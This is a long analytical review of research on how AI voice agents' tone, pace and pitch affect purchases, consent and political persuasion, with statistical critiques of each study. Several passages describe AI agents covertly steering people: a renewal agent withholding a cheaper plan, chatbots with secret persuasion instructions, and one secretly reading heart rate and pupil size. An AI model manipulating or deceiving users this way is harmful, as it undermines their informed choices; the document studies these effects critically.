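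Customers also can't hear which kind of agent they are dealing with. When the answer is correct, an agent whose voice reflects its confidence can sound identical to one whose voice is always firm. A customer could learn the difference over many calls by noticing when the agent turns out to be wrong, but most people don't get many renewal calls from the same company. On a first call, they need evidence from outside the voice, such as published test results or a regulator's audit.

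Confidence is only part of what people hear in a trustworthy voice. The renewal agent could be 99 percent sure that the customer qualifies for a cheaper plan but have instructions not to mention it. It would then quote the expensive plan's price in a firm, steady voice, and its tone would match its confidence.

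## Experiments on choices, purchases and consent

A firm, steady voice may lead more customers to buy the expensive plan when the renewal agent quotes it, or it may make no difference. Ratings of trustworthiness can't show which is true, so an experimenter has to give people something to choose, buy or agree to, and change how the offer sounds without changing the offer itself.

Only a few researchers have run such experiments with synthetic voices. In some, one voice read one option and a different voice read another. In others, each person heard a single voice, and the researchers compared groups that heard different voices. A renewal agent normally reads out every option itself, so experiments that use a different voice for each option may exaggerate what a company could achieve by changing the agent's tone.

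### Two meals, two voices

In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024), 101 people chose between meals, such as grilled chicken with quinoa or grilled cod with wild rice. Each person heard four pairs and answered "Which option do you find more appealing?" For 73 people, an older concatenative voice read one meal in each pair and a neural voice read the other. The other 28, a control group, heard the older voice read both. The researchers picked food because people usually decide what to eat without much thought, so the voice should be more able to influence their choice.

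People favoured the meals that the neural voices read. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.27, which Dubiel and colleagues call small to medium.

That p-value is probably too low. The test has a sample size of 146, twice the 73 people who heard two voices. It seems to treat the number of times each person chose the neural voice and the number of times they chose the older one as if they came from different people. But the second number adds no information, because someone who chose the neural voice three times out of four must have chosen the older voice once.

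Counting each person once leaves two comparisons: people who always chose the neural voice against people who never did, and people who chose it three times against people who chose it once. The test statistic halves, from 10.5 to about 5.3. With two degrees of freedom instead of four, p rises to about 0.07, so the evidence that there is any preference is weaker. The estimated size of the preference, Cramér's V, stays at 0.27 because the sample size also halves.

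Even if the preference is real, its cause is unclear, because the older voice differed from the two neural voices in pace, pitch and method of synthesis all at once. The older voice spoke at 100 words per minute, with a low average pitch (93 Hz) that varied little. The neural voices spoke at 150 and 180 words per minute, were 5 to 6 semitones higher and varied their pitch much more. A list of ingredients may be hard to follow at 100 words per minute, and 50 people in a separate listening test rated the older voice as harder to understand, less enjoyable and less suitable for presenting food. Comparing the two neural voices doesn't reveal the cause either, since people liked them about equally and chose the meals they presented about equally often.

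This result is of little help to a company deciding how to set the pitch or pace of a single modern voice. It is more relevant to services that use several voices. Dubiel and colleagues warn that a company could pass customers to an agent with a less attractive voice when they want to cancel a subscription.

### From one choice in 34 to 21

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most dramatic results in this field. Its 36 participants used a mock website in Mandarin with female synthetic voices. In one type of task, they chose one of three options, one of which was the target the researchers wanted them to pick. The target was a product when participants were shopping and a false statement when they were looking for the answer to a question. The researchers compared how often people chose the target when the voice was neutral and when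 it had a style, such as authoritative, friendly or emotional. Each style had a normal and an exaggerated version.

In the shopping task, people chose the target 2.9 percent of the time when the voice was neutral, 35.3 percent when it was authoritative and 61.7 percent when it was authoritative and exaggerated. The abstract describes this as an effect of "up to +2027.6%". That figure is a relative change:

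relative change = (new share − old share) / old share = (61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 = 20.276

The absolute change is 61.7 − 2.9, or 58.8 percentage points. Both numbers are arithmetically correct, but the relative one is enormous mainly because the starting share is tiny. The other results for this type of task make that obvious:

| Task and style | Neutral voice | Styled voice | Absolute change | Relative change |
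|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, authoritative (exaggerated) | 2.9% | 61.7% | +58.8 points | +2,028% |
| Questions, authoritative (normal) | 22.7% | 77.3% | +54.6 points | +241% |
| Questions, emotional (normal) | 27.2% | 81.8% | +54.6 points | +201% |
| Questions, friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% | +21.1 points | +61% |

The top three rows show almost the same absolute change, but one relative change is about ten times as large as the others. Relative changes are also unstable when the base is small. The paper gives percentages rather than counts, but 2.9, 35.3 and 61.7 percent match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. With those counts, the rise is exactly 2,000 percent, and the remaining 27.6 percentage points come from rounding. If one more person had chosen the target in the neutral voice, the rise would have been 950 percent, but the absolute change would have fallen only from 59 to 56 percentage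 points.

An absolute change of 59 points is still huge, and chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 1 choice to 21. But the starting point is oddly low. People choosing at random among three options would pick the target about 11 times out of 34, and the probability of their picking it once or never is only about 1 in 50,000. Participants must have had some reason to avoid this product when the voice was neutral, perhaps because it was unappealing. The normal authoritative voice raised its share to 35 percent, roughly what random choice would produce.

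The starting shares in the table also range from 2.9 to 34.8 percent, although the voice was neutral in every case. Zhang and colleagues varied which materials went with which version of the voice. This should have evened out differences between products, but may not have with so few choices in each condition. If the product in the neutral round was worse than the one in the exaggerated round, some of the 59 points are due to the product rather than the voice.

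Another possible explanation is that the target stood out because its competitors all had the neutral voice. Participants might have remembered it better for that reason, or guessed that the experimenters wanted them to choose it. A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations by giving the competitors the authoritative voice and the target the neutral one. The target should then lose choices if authority persuades people, whereas a gain would mean that standing out is enough.

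### What "friendly" and "urgent" sounded like

Zhang and colleagues published both their intended settings and measurements of the finished recordings, which many papers don't do. The two don't always match:

| Voice | Intended delivery | Measured average pitch | Measured pace (sound onsets per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Like an ordinary commercial assistant | 248 Hz | 4.6 |
| Authoritative, exaggerated | Slow, low pitch | 222 Hz | 3.9 |
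| Friendly, normal | Moderate pace, higher pitch | 225 Hz | 3.9 |
| Urgent, exaggerated | Fast, slightly high pitch | 295 Hz | 4.2 |
| Emotional, normal | Moderate pace, variable pitch | 323 Hz | 4.0 |
| Emotional, exaggerated | The same, but stronger | 293 Hz | 3.8 |

The authoritative voice came out as planned. The friendly voice was meant to be higher than usual, but it was nearly 2 semitones lower than the neutral one, with almost the same pitch and pace as the exaggerated authoritative voice. The urgent voice was slower than the neutral one and about 6 decibels quieter, though it was meant to be louder. Pace depends partly on the text, so the pace comparisons are rough. Even so, this experiment does not support the claim that fast speech makes people hurry.

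The exaggerated version of the emotional voice was closer to neutral than the normal version in both average pitch and pitch variation. This complicates Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that moderate emotion persuades people and exaggerated emotion puts them off, although their participants did complain about excessive emotion.

Listeners could tell the styles apart. In a preliminary test, 24 listeners picked the right label out of six for 72 percent of the recordings, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Something other than pitch and pace must have helped them, possibly voice quality, because the researchers also used different preset voices from a commercial speech engine. The harmonics-to-noise ratio was about 17 dB for the neutral and friendly voices but only about 12 dB for the authoritative and emotional ones, so those two may have sounded like different speakers.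 They also produced the largest gains in the question task, which fits the idea that the target gained because it stood out, though three styles are too few to show a pattern.

The wording may have helped too, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted both the text and the voice to suit each other. They describe the text edits as minimal, but when an authoritative voice reads an authoritative sentence, both could influence the listener.

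The researchers recruited 14 men and 22 women, with an average age under 23, by asking people to pass the invitation on. The results may not carry over to older customers or to other languages, especially since Mandarin also uses pitch to distinguish words.

### Purchase intentions and trust

The effects were far smaller in the other tasks, where participants heard a message and gave a rating on a seven-point scale. An emotional voice raised intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, and a friendly one raised it from 2.88 to 3.23. An urgent voice raised it from 3.50 to 3.74, but an exaggerated version lowered it to 3.24. One participant said the urgency was motivating at first and then provoked resistance.

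Differences in the starting ratings are a problem here too. Ratings for the neutral voice range from 2.88 to 3.50, and this difference of 0.62 is almost as large as the largest gain from any style, 0.64. The emotional voice looks much more effective than the urgent one because it started lower, but they ended at nearly the same rating (3.76 and 3.74). Intensity had no significant overall effect on intention to buy. Its effect did differ significantly between styles, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that styled voices sell more.

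Styled voices could also reduce trust. Friendly and urgent voices were meant to make people believe a false factual claim, but trust fell from 4.91 to 4.42 with the friendly voice and from 4.78 to 3.85 with the urgent one. An emotional voice raised it only slightly, from 4.97 to 5.20. Participants found the friendly delivery too casual for the subject, and one compared it to a sales pitch. In another task, on the credibility of reviews, an emotional voice lowered trust from 4.41 to 3.47. That task was meant to make people discount information, so it's unclear whether the fall means the manipulation failed.

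A company could therefore lose trust by making its agent sound friendlier. The renewal notice contains a fact about price and an implicit invitation to keep paying, which might call for different tones.

Experiments on product recommendations also leave it unclear which part of the voice matters. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a synthetic voice read Amazon product reviews. People were more willing to follow its buying suggestions when the tone was positive or neutral. Middle-aged male voices and younger female voices were also more persuasive.

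However, as in the trust experiment by Pias, Freel and colleagues, the positive tone was used only for good reviews and the negative tone only for bad ones, so comparing the two tones directly would also compare good reviews with bad ones. Isolating the effect of tone requires comparing positive with neutral for the good reviews and negative with neutral for the bad ones.

Age raises a similar difficulty. The researchers changed both pitch and speech rate to make a voice sound younger or older, so the effect they attribute to age is the combined effect of those changes. They dropped the oldest voices because listeners in pilot tests couldn't tell their age. The effect also went in opposite directions for male and female voices, so it doesn't support a rule such as "raise the pitch to sell more".

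Speakers normally stress what is new to the listener. This is some of the most useful prosody, though it expresses no emotion. A helpful agent stresses "Friday" if a customer has asked when the subscription renews, and "twelve dollars" if the customer has asked about the price. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that fitted its prosody to what the user already knew. Each of the 212 participants received a camera recommendation from this agent, an agent with a standard voice or a text agent.

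People had a better opinion of the brand after talking to the agent with fitted prosody than after using the text agent, apparently because the voice agent seemed more human and its advice more personal. But the two agents differed in medium as well as prosody. A comparison with the standard voice would isolate the prosody, and the abstract reports no advantage over that voice. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the fitted stress persuaded people.

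Hearing an offer instead of reading it can itself affect what people buy. In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela report eleven studies in which shoppers chose expensive upgrades more often with a voice assistant than on a screen or by text. They argue that listening takes mental effort, which makes it harder to take in costs but not benefits. If that is right, a renewal agent might sell expensive plans more often than a web page would, even with a completely flat voice. An experiment that compares a persuasive voice with text can't separate this effect from the effect of tone.

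### "Please choose Decline or Accept"

In the best experiment on consent, Leschanowsky and colleagues kept the voice the same and changed a single word in an app's request to use someone's personal data. They preregistered their two main experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first experiment, 343 people in Britain read or heard a request and rated how likely they were to accept it. They said they were less likely to accept a moderately intrusive request when they heard it than when they read it, but mild and very intrusive requests showed no clear difference. Unlike in the shopping studies, speech was no more persuasive than writing. Some participants wanted a written version or a link, and one wrote that the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

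The researchers wanted the manipulation in the second experiment to sound natural, so they tested several changes of speed on 20 listeners. Slowing down "Accept" made it sound less natural, but speeding up either word did not. They chose to speed up one word by 20 percent. Most listeners in a separate group could hear this change when they compared the recordings directly.

The 594 participants in this experiment heard a request from an imaginary fitness app. In the mildest version, the app asked for their fitness goals and gender, and would share the data with nobody and delete it after the interaction. In the most intrusive version, it asked for their medical history, and would share the data with companies worldwide and keep it for ten years. Each request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". One group heard both words at normal speed, another heard a faster "Decline" and a third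 heard a faster "Accept". Participants then clicked a button.

The researchers expected people to choose the slower word, because listeners tend to hear longer words as more prominent. A hurried "Decline" should therefore produce more acceptances and a hurried "Accept" fewer. These are the shares who accepted:

| Intrusiveness of the request | Both words at normal speed | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
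|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Medium | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| High | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The faster "Decline" was followed by slightly more acceptances at every request level, as predicted. But the faster "Accept" was also followed by more acceptances for the low and medium requests, contrary to the prediction. None of the differences within a level was statistically significant, even before the researchers corrected for running three tests. The largest, a rise from 39.7 to 55.8 percent, has a margin of error of about 17 points because each group had only about 50 to 80 people.

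Leschanowsky and colleagues then combined the two groups that had heard a faster word and compared them with the control group across all levels. The difference was significant (p = 0.047, or 0.036 after they added measures of participants' habits and attitudes). In the model without those measures, the odds of acceptance were about 1.5 times as high for the combined group as for the control group. If 40 percent of people would otherwise accept a request, this would raise acceptance to about 50 percent (from odds of 40:60 to about 60:60).

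This result needs a lot of caution. The researchers combined the groups after seeing that both had moved in the same direction, and a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence when researchers choose the test partly based on the data. Combining the groups also discards the direction of the effect, which was their main prediction. They recommend caution themselves, but the abstract says without qualification that the changes in speed "shifted users' decisions towards acceptance".

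They suggest that two equally prominent words make people think about the choice, while an imbalance makes them accept out of habit. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. A new experiment could test it by speeding up both words. If the imbalance matters, that recording should have no effect, while speeding up either "Accept" or "Decline" alone should again increase acceptance.

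The content of the request also affected acceptance, as the table shows. With both words at normal speed, acceptance fell by 62 points from the mildest version to the most intrusive. Most people refused to share their medical history however the voice pronounced "Decline".

The voice may have more influence in real requests than in this experiment, where participants could replay the recording, take as long as they liked, and knew that the app didn't exist. But Amazon's spoken consent feature stops waiting after eight seconds. Leschanowsky and colleagues also propose using prosody to protect users, with a pause after "Decline" and a higher pitch on "or", so that listeners notice they have a choice without either answer sounding preferred. They didn't test whether this works.

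### Whether people noticed

All three experiments that measured awareness have led to the claim that voices influence people without their noticing. But a person might notice a tone without realising that it affected them, or realise this without suspecting that somebody planned the effect.

At the end of Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, participants identified the style of the voice correctly 76 percent of the time. In the preliminary test, listeners correctly told normal from exaggerated versions only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In interviews, many participants described the voice as important to their decisions, and one said, "Tone dominates over content; it drives purchase decisions." Nobody seems to have suspected manipulation, and the few who mentioned changes in the voice took them for a normal feature of shopping or news.

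These participants were reviewing recordings of their own sessions when the researchers asked about the voice, which may have made it seem more important in hindsight. Their answers still show that people can notice a voice, and even say it influenced them, without becoming suspicious of it.

Dubiel and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, seven possible influences on their choice of meals. "The way the assistant presented the menu options" had the lowest average rank, but it was significantly below only three others: the ingredients, familiarity with the cuisine and good experiences with similar dishes. Its average rating was 2.95, near the middle of the scale, so people thought the presentation had some influence. Those who had heard two different voices rated it higher than the control group did (p = 0.017), as expected if some of them had noticed. The researchers conclude only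 that people may underestimate the influence, not that they are unaware of it.

The consent experiment shows why such ratings are hard to interpret. Participants rated how much the speed of "Accept" and "Decline" had contributed to their decision, and the average was 3.2 out of 7. People who had heard an altered word gave no higher ratings than the control group, who attributed a modest influence to speed even though they had heard both words at normal speed. The ratings probably reflect people's general beliefs about what affects decisions more than any memory of being affected. Participants who had heard an altered word didn't regret their choices more either, but they would have had little reason to if the alteration had little effect.

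Researchers could measure this better by telling people afterwards exactly how the voice was set, playing them a neutral version and letting them change their choice, but none of these experiments did so. The share who switched would roughly indicate how many had chosen against their considered preference. These ratings are not evidence of whether influence is wrong *because* people don't notice it, which is an ethical question.

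### Small effects and large samples

The large effects on choices come from experiments in which voices competed and a distinctive voice could attract attention whatever its tone. When people rated a single message, styled voices usually moved the rating by less than one point out of seven, sometimes in the wrong direction. When a single voice read both options and only one word changed, the planned tests found no effect. Nobody in the five prosody experiments spent their own money. The best guess from this evidence is that tone has a modest effect on sales for a renewal agent with one voice, and that designers can't yet reliably predict whether it will raise or lower them.

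A modest effect could still matter to a company and its customers. If a change of tone persuaded an extra 5 percent of callers to keep their subscriptions, that would be 5,000 people for every 100,000 calls. The usual experiments are too small to detect this, because a researcher needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a rise from 40 to 45 percent. That is more than twenty times as many as in a typical group in the consent experiment.

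For *The Sound of Persuasion*, about 4,300 people discussed politics with AI agents by telephone, and whether the voice sounded male or female made no overall difference to persuasion. A company with a busy renewal line can also run a test of this size on its ordinary calls, without needing to explain why one delivery works better or publish the result.

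## Influence in real calls, and fitting the voice to the listener

Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five tests of this kind across 123,946 ordinary outbound calls by an AI agent. They assigned the voices at random and found none that worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a coquettish one. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its apparent gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The results also varied with the customer's gender and city, the product's price, and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend.

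The experiments also varied the script. Statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing, so "Your plan renews on Friday" might work better than "Shall we renew your plan on Friday?" Questions usually have their own intonation, but this is mainly a change of wording.

Gentle and stern tones both did well, which is surprising because they are close to opposites. Perhaps customers mainly dislike a flirtatious sales line and don't much mind which serious tone they hear instead. This ranking gives a company little help in choosing between a gentle and a stern renewal agent.

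The abstract gives the order of the tones but no effect sizes, and with this many calls even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose one experiment splits 25,000 calls between two voices, and about 10 percent of customers say yes. The margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, so a gain of one point would be statistically significant but far too small to count as control over what people buy.

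Showing that the best voice depends on the situation takes more data than showing that one voice beats another. If half the calls go to women and half to men, the estimated difference in effect between them has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. Researchers who check gender, price, city and day of the week also have several chances to find a pattern by luck. A company should therefore test such a pattern again on its own calls before acting on it, for example by giving weekend customers a different voice.

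Vendors, who have products to sell, also publish tests like this, with less detail. Salient's *I'm Sorry. Now Pay Me* (2025) describes 6,600 debt-collection calls in which five voices read the same script. The winner, by "double digits", sounded like a slightly apologetic woman in her mid-twenties. "Double digits" could mean a lead of ten percentage points or of 10 percent. If the company divided the calls evenly, each voice made 1,320 of them. If a typical voice persuaded 20 percent of people to pay, a lead of ten percentage points would be far too large to be chance, but a lead of 10 percent, from 20 to 22, would fall within the margin of error of about 3 points.

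### Male and female callers

*The Sound of Persuasion* found no overall difference in persuasion between male and female voices in political phone calls. Participants first answered three questions about US defence spending and three about aid to the poor. The researchers, led by the political scientist Ethan Busby, then randomly assigned each person a topic and a voice, balancing the groups by gender and party (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

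A report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), describes how the calls worked. Software transcribed what the participant said, the language model GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents read it out. Over two or three minutes, the agent asked for the participant's opinion and then argued for the opposite. It had the same instructions whichever voice it used.

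On average, people moved towards the agent's position, more on defence than on aid, and women moved more than men. The project's summary reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. This effect was reportedly small and came from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing, which is a good reason not to rely on it much.

The study found no overall difference between male and female voices, and this result is fairly precise. With about 2,150 people per type of voice, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make it smaller. A large average advantage for male voices is therefore very unlikely, at least in short calls on these two topics. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking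 to an AI, which may have weakened any extra authority that people give to a man's voice.

Prosody may still matter in such calls. Male and female voices differ a lot in pitch. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch, in *Match or Mismatch?*, cite research in which people heard voices at about 120 Hz as male and at about 225 Hz as female, a gap of nearly 11 semitones. But listeners hear a gap that large as a change of speaker, and probably judge whether a voice is high or low *for a man* or *for a woman*. Dolan mentions experiments from 2015 in which voters tended to prefer candidates with lower-pitched voices, which they associated with strength and competence. Lowering one woman's voice by 3 semitones might affect persuasion more than replacing her with a man, but Busby's comparison can't test this.

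The comparison also averages over other differences between the voices. If a lively female voice persuaded more people than a flat one, the average for female voices would not show it. Nobody in the experiment heard the same voice in both a gentle and a stern version, or both with and without a pause before the main argument. Developers usually change these settings after picking a voice.

### Salespeople and machines

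*Whispers in Your Mind* (2026) comes closer to those settings, but with human speakers. It combines data from more than 8,000 telephone sales calls in China with a randomised experiment, and examines the loudness and brightness of the salesperson's voice. Brightness depends on how much of the sound's energy is at high frequencies. New customers were more likely to buy when the voice was loud and bright, while existing customers were more likely to buy again when it was loud but less bright. The suggested explanation is that new customers respond to a voice that sounds excited, and existing customers to one that sounds competent. Neither feature affected how much people bought.

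The sales calls alone couldn't establish that the voice caused the purchases, because a salesperson who hears that a customer is interested may well get excited and sound brighter. The randomised experiment guards against this problem. For the renewal agent, which calls only existing customers, the findings support using a darker voice. They give less guidance on volume, because customers set that on their own phones. Brightness depends partly on timbre, the character that distinguishes one voice from another at the same pitch and loudness, so the company might have to pick a different voice instead of adjusting the one it has.

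In *Emotion vs. information*, Jing, Xu and colleagues compared AI callers with people in two experiments, one at the call centre of a large securities company and one online. They found that AI calls were better at providing information, which could raise customers' interest, but worse at empathy, which could lower it.

A warmer voice could help, but replacing a human caller with an AI changes the words, the timing of replies and what customers believe about the caller, as well as the prosody, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the empathy gap comes from the sound. A customer who wants somebody to understand a worry about losing money may not care how sympathetic the voice is if its answer ignores the worry.

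Debt collection is a harder test because agreeing costs people money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting late borrowers to repay. Bringing in humans on the sixth day closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by an AI had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. People may find it easier to break a promise to a machine, in which case changing the voice's tone would not fully close the gap. Voice agents have become quicker and more fluent since the study, so the gap may have narrowed.

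Making a call more conversational doesn't guarantee success either. *Monologue vs. Dialogue*, by Ma, Han and colleagues, found in a telemarketing experiment with 90,000 people that traditional one-way calls had an 18.43 percent higher response rate than calls in which an AI agent talked with the customer. The difference is relative, so if 5 percent of people responded to the agent, about 5.9 percent would have responded to the one-way call.

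### What the caller says

The evidence that the content of a conversation persuades people is much stronger, and most of it comes from text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in typed conversations. The people included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement.

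The researchers then tried to find out why. They restricted the AI to replies about as long and as slow as the debaters' replies had been:

| Persuader | Words per reply | Time to reply | Shift in agreement | Time to speak the reply at 180 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points | 18 seconds |
| AI without restrictions | 294 | Under 1 second | 13 to 14 points | 98 seconds |
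| AI with restrictions | 51 | 92 seconds | About 10 points | 17 seconds |

The shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. By this stage the debaters had also had two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The unrestricted AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

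Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. The restriction changed both reply length and waiting time, so this comparison can't separate their effects, and people may just have found the slow version less impressive. Still, the information explanation is plausible, because longer replies have room for more facts and answers to more objections.

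A voice agent would probably lose some of this advantage, because a 294-word reply takes 98 seconds to say, as the last column of the table shows. Few customers will listen to a sales agent for that long without interrupting, whereas a reader can skim the reply and stop at the interesting part. A telephone call therefore restricts an AI in much the same way as the experiment did.

Pace also affects how much an agent can say. At 234 words per minute, which is 30 percent faster, the long reply takes about 75 seconds. In a three-minute call, a fast agent has time for more arguments than a slow one, so it could persuade more people even if its speed didn't make it sound more confident. To measure the effect of pace alone, an experimenter has to keep the script the same and let the calls differ in length.

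The AI lost 4.2 points without its length and speed, while swapping male for female voices in Busby's calls made no clear difference. The two experiments used different countries, topics and media, so their results can't show how much content matters relative to delivery. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning customers to hear the renewal agent give either two or six reasons to stay, in either a flat or a gentle voice. Until then, the best guess is that a company gains more from better arguments than from a better tone. Hackenburg and colleagues' text-based AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, and none of the laboratory experiments on prosody has a comparable result.

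### Persuasion in ordinary use

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a topic. In ordinary life, they might never start that conversation, or might stop listening. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for everyday tasks, such as planning trips, for four weeks before the experiment began.

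For the next eight weeks, some people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to mention the subject only where it came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. Others used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

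The covert campaign moved people by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the difference came from a shortage of opportunities. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to get paid, and the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer them towards economics. Even so, 40 percent of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the campaign affected only the other 60 percent, its average effect on them was

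0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so missed opportunities can't fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were brief remarks in conversations about something else. People also had time to forget them, while the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. The covert effect probably faded somewhat, because in a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 after three weeks.

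None of this was about prosody, and it would be wrong to divide the effects of voices by ten as well. The covert campaign was weaker because the chatbot had few opportunities to argue for basic income. A gentle voice can have its effect from the first "hello", and the renewal agent doesn't need to wait for the subject of renewals to come up.

Other things could still weaken the effect. Real customers may be cooking or driving during the call, they can hang up, and many already know whether they want the service. A laboratory participant has nothing to do but listen. The difference between 0.36 and 0.034 suggests that attention in an experiment differs from attention in life, though exactly how much this reduces the effect of voices is unknown.

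In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use systems that out-persuade experts in studies, so if those studies reflected real life, the results should be visible. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is a reasonable challenge to dramatic predictions, but a weaker one to claims of small commercial effects, which nobody could see without a controlled comparison.

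### Voices like the customer's own

If no voice suits everyone, a company can try to choose one for each customer, for example one that resembles the customer's own. *UC research*, a June 2026 news article from the University of Cincinnati, describes a study in which the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun used voice-recognition techniques to measure how similar people's timbre was.

Hyun first analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and then over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The Kickstarter campaigns had no particular listener to compare with, so Hyun measured how close each speaker's voice was to the average voice of the target population. In both cases, greater vocal similarity was associated with more success, and on Kickstarter the difference was hundreds of dollars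 per contributor. In four experiments with advertisements, listeners also placed more trust in speakers who sounded similar or familiar.

The television and crowdfunding data have obvious alternative explanations. Two people with a similar timbre are often of the same sex and similar in age, and an investor might favour someone of their own sex and age regardless of voice. On Kickstarter, the amount each person contributes depends heavily on the price of the product, so hundreds of dollars per contributor seems too much to attribute to timbre. The four experiments are better evidence that similarity itself can increase trust.

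Timbre isn't part of prosody, so choosing a voice for its timbre changes who seems to be speaking, not how they speak. A company may not need a recording of the customer to fit the voice to them, since the Kickstarter result suggests that an average voice for the region might be enough.

It could go further and clone the customer's voice, which can now take only a few seconds of audio. *Digital Lyrebirds*, in *Management Science*, presents experimental evidence that voice-based deepfakes influence trust. Cloning mainly changes identity, although a clone can also pick up the speaker's prosody. To separate the effects of identity and prosody, an experimenter could give the clone somebody else's rhythm, or give a stranger's voice the customer's rhythm, and see which one people trust.

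### Matching a personality

Reinkemeier and Gnewuch changed only the delivery, using markup to make two German voices, one male and one female, sound extraverted (high, fast and loud) or introverted (low, slow and quiet). The extraverted female voice spoke at 151 words per minute and the introverted one at 103. Each of the 380 participants listened to a recording of one of the four voices helping a customer buy a book, and imagined being that customer.

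People trusted the assistant more when its personality matched their own. On a seven-point scale, their average trust in its integrity was 5.02 with a match and 4.38 without one, compared with 5.56 and 5.04 for competence and 5.16 and 4.56 for benevolence. Sharing the assistant's gender made no significant difference. The gains from matching personality were larger than those from most styled voices in the experiments on purchase intentions, and they seem to support giving lively customers a lively renewal agent.

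However, the way the researchers defined a match is a serious problem. Participants rated both the assistant and themselves on words such as "outgoing", "enthusiastic" and "cheerful", and the half with the most similar pairs of ratings counted as matched, regardless of which voice they had heard. Someone who liked the voice may have trusted it more and also called it cheerful and enthusiastic, which is how people like to describe themselves. Liking the voice would then produce both the match and the trust.

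Random assignment doesn't help here, because it determined which voice people heard, not how they rated it. A better analysis of the same data would test whether the fast, loud voice gained more trust from extraverts than from introverts, relative to the slow, quiet one. If it did, matching the voice to the listener would have a real effect. If everyone preferred the same voice, the company could use it for everybody.

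Matching also requires the company to know its customers' personalities. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch point out that people are often unwilling to share such information, and suggest inferring it automatically from how they speak. Extraverts tend to talk faster and louder. A renewal agent might therefore classify a customer after the first few sentences, but it would probably mistake someone shouting over traffic for an extravert and use the lively voice.

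### Adapting during the call

Other systems respond to changes in the customer's mood during a call. PolyAI's *How tone-shifting tech is improving employee and customer experiences* advertises telephone agents that detect frustration and switch to a more empathetic tone. This is marketing, so it is evidence that companies want such agents but doesn't show that changing tone works.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more intrusive kind of adaptation. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets talked with a chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In two of their four conversations, after every turn, the headset sent the chatbot data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants did not learn that it could read these signals until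 after the second conversation.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, their opinions shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points once participants knew about the sensing. But the informed conversations always came last, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the fall.

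The "tone" the chatbot chose was a writing style, and the researchers measured differences in its wording. About 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark with sensing, compared with 92 percent without. Jia and colleagues also found that statements worked better than questions, so the more assertive phrasing might account for some of the effect. The experiment doesn't show that a voice that slows down when a customer's heart races would be more persuasive.

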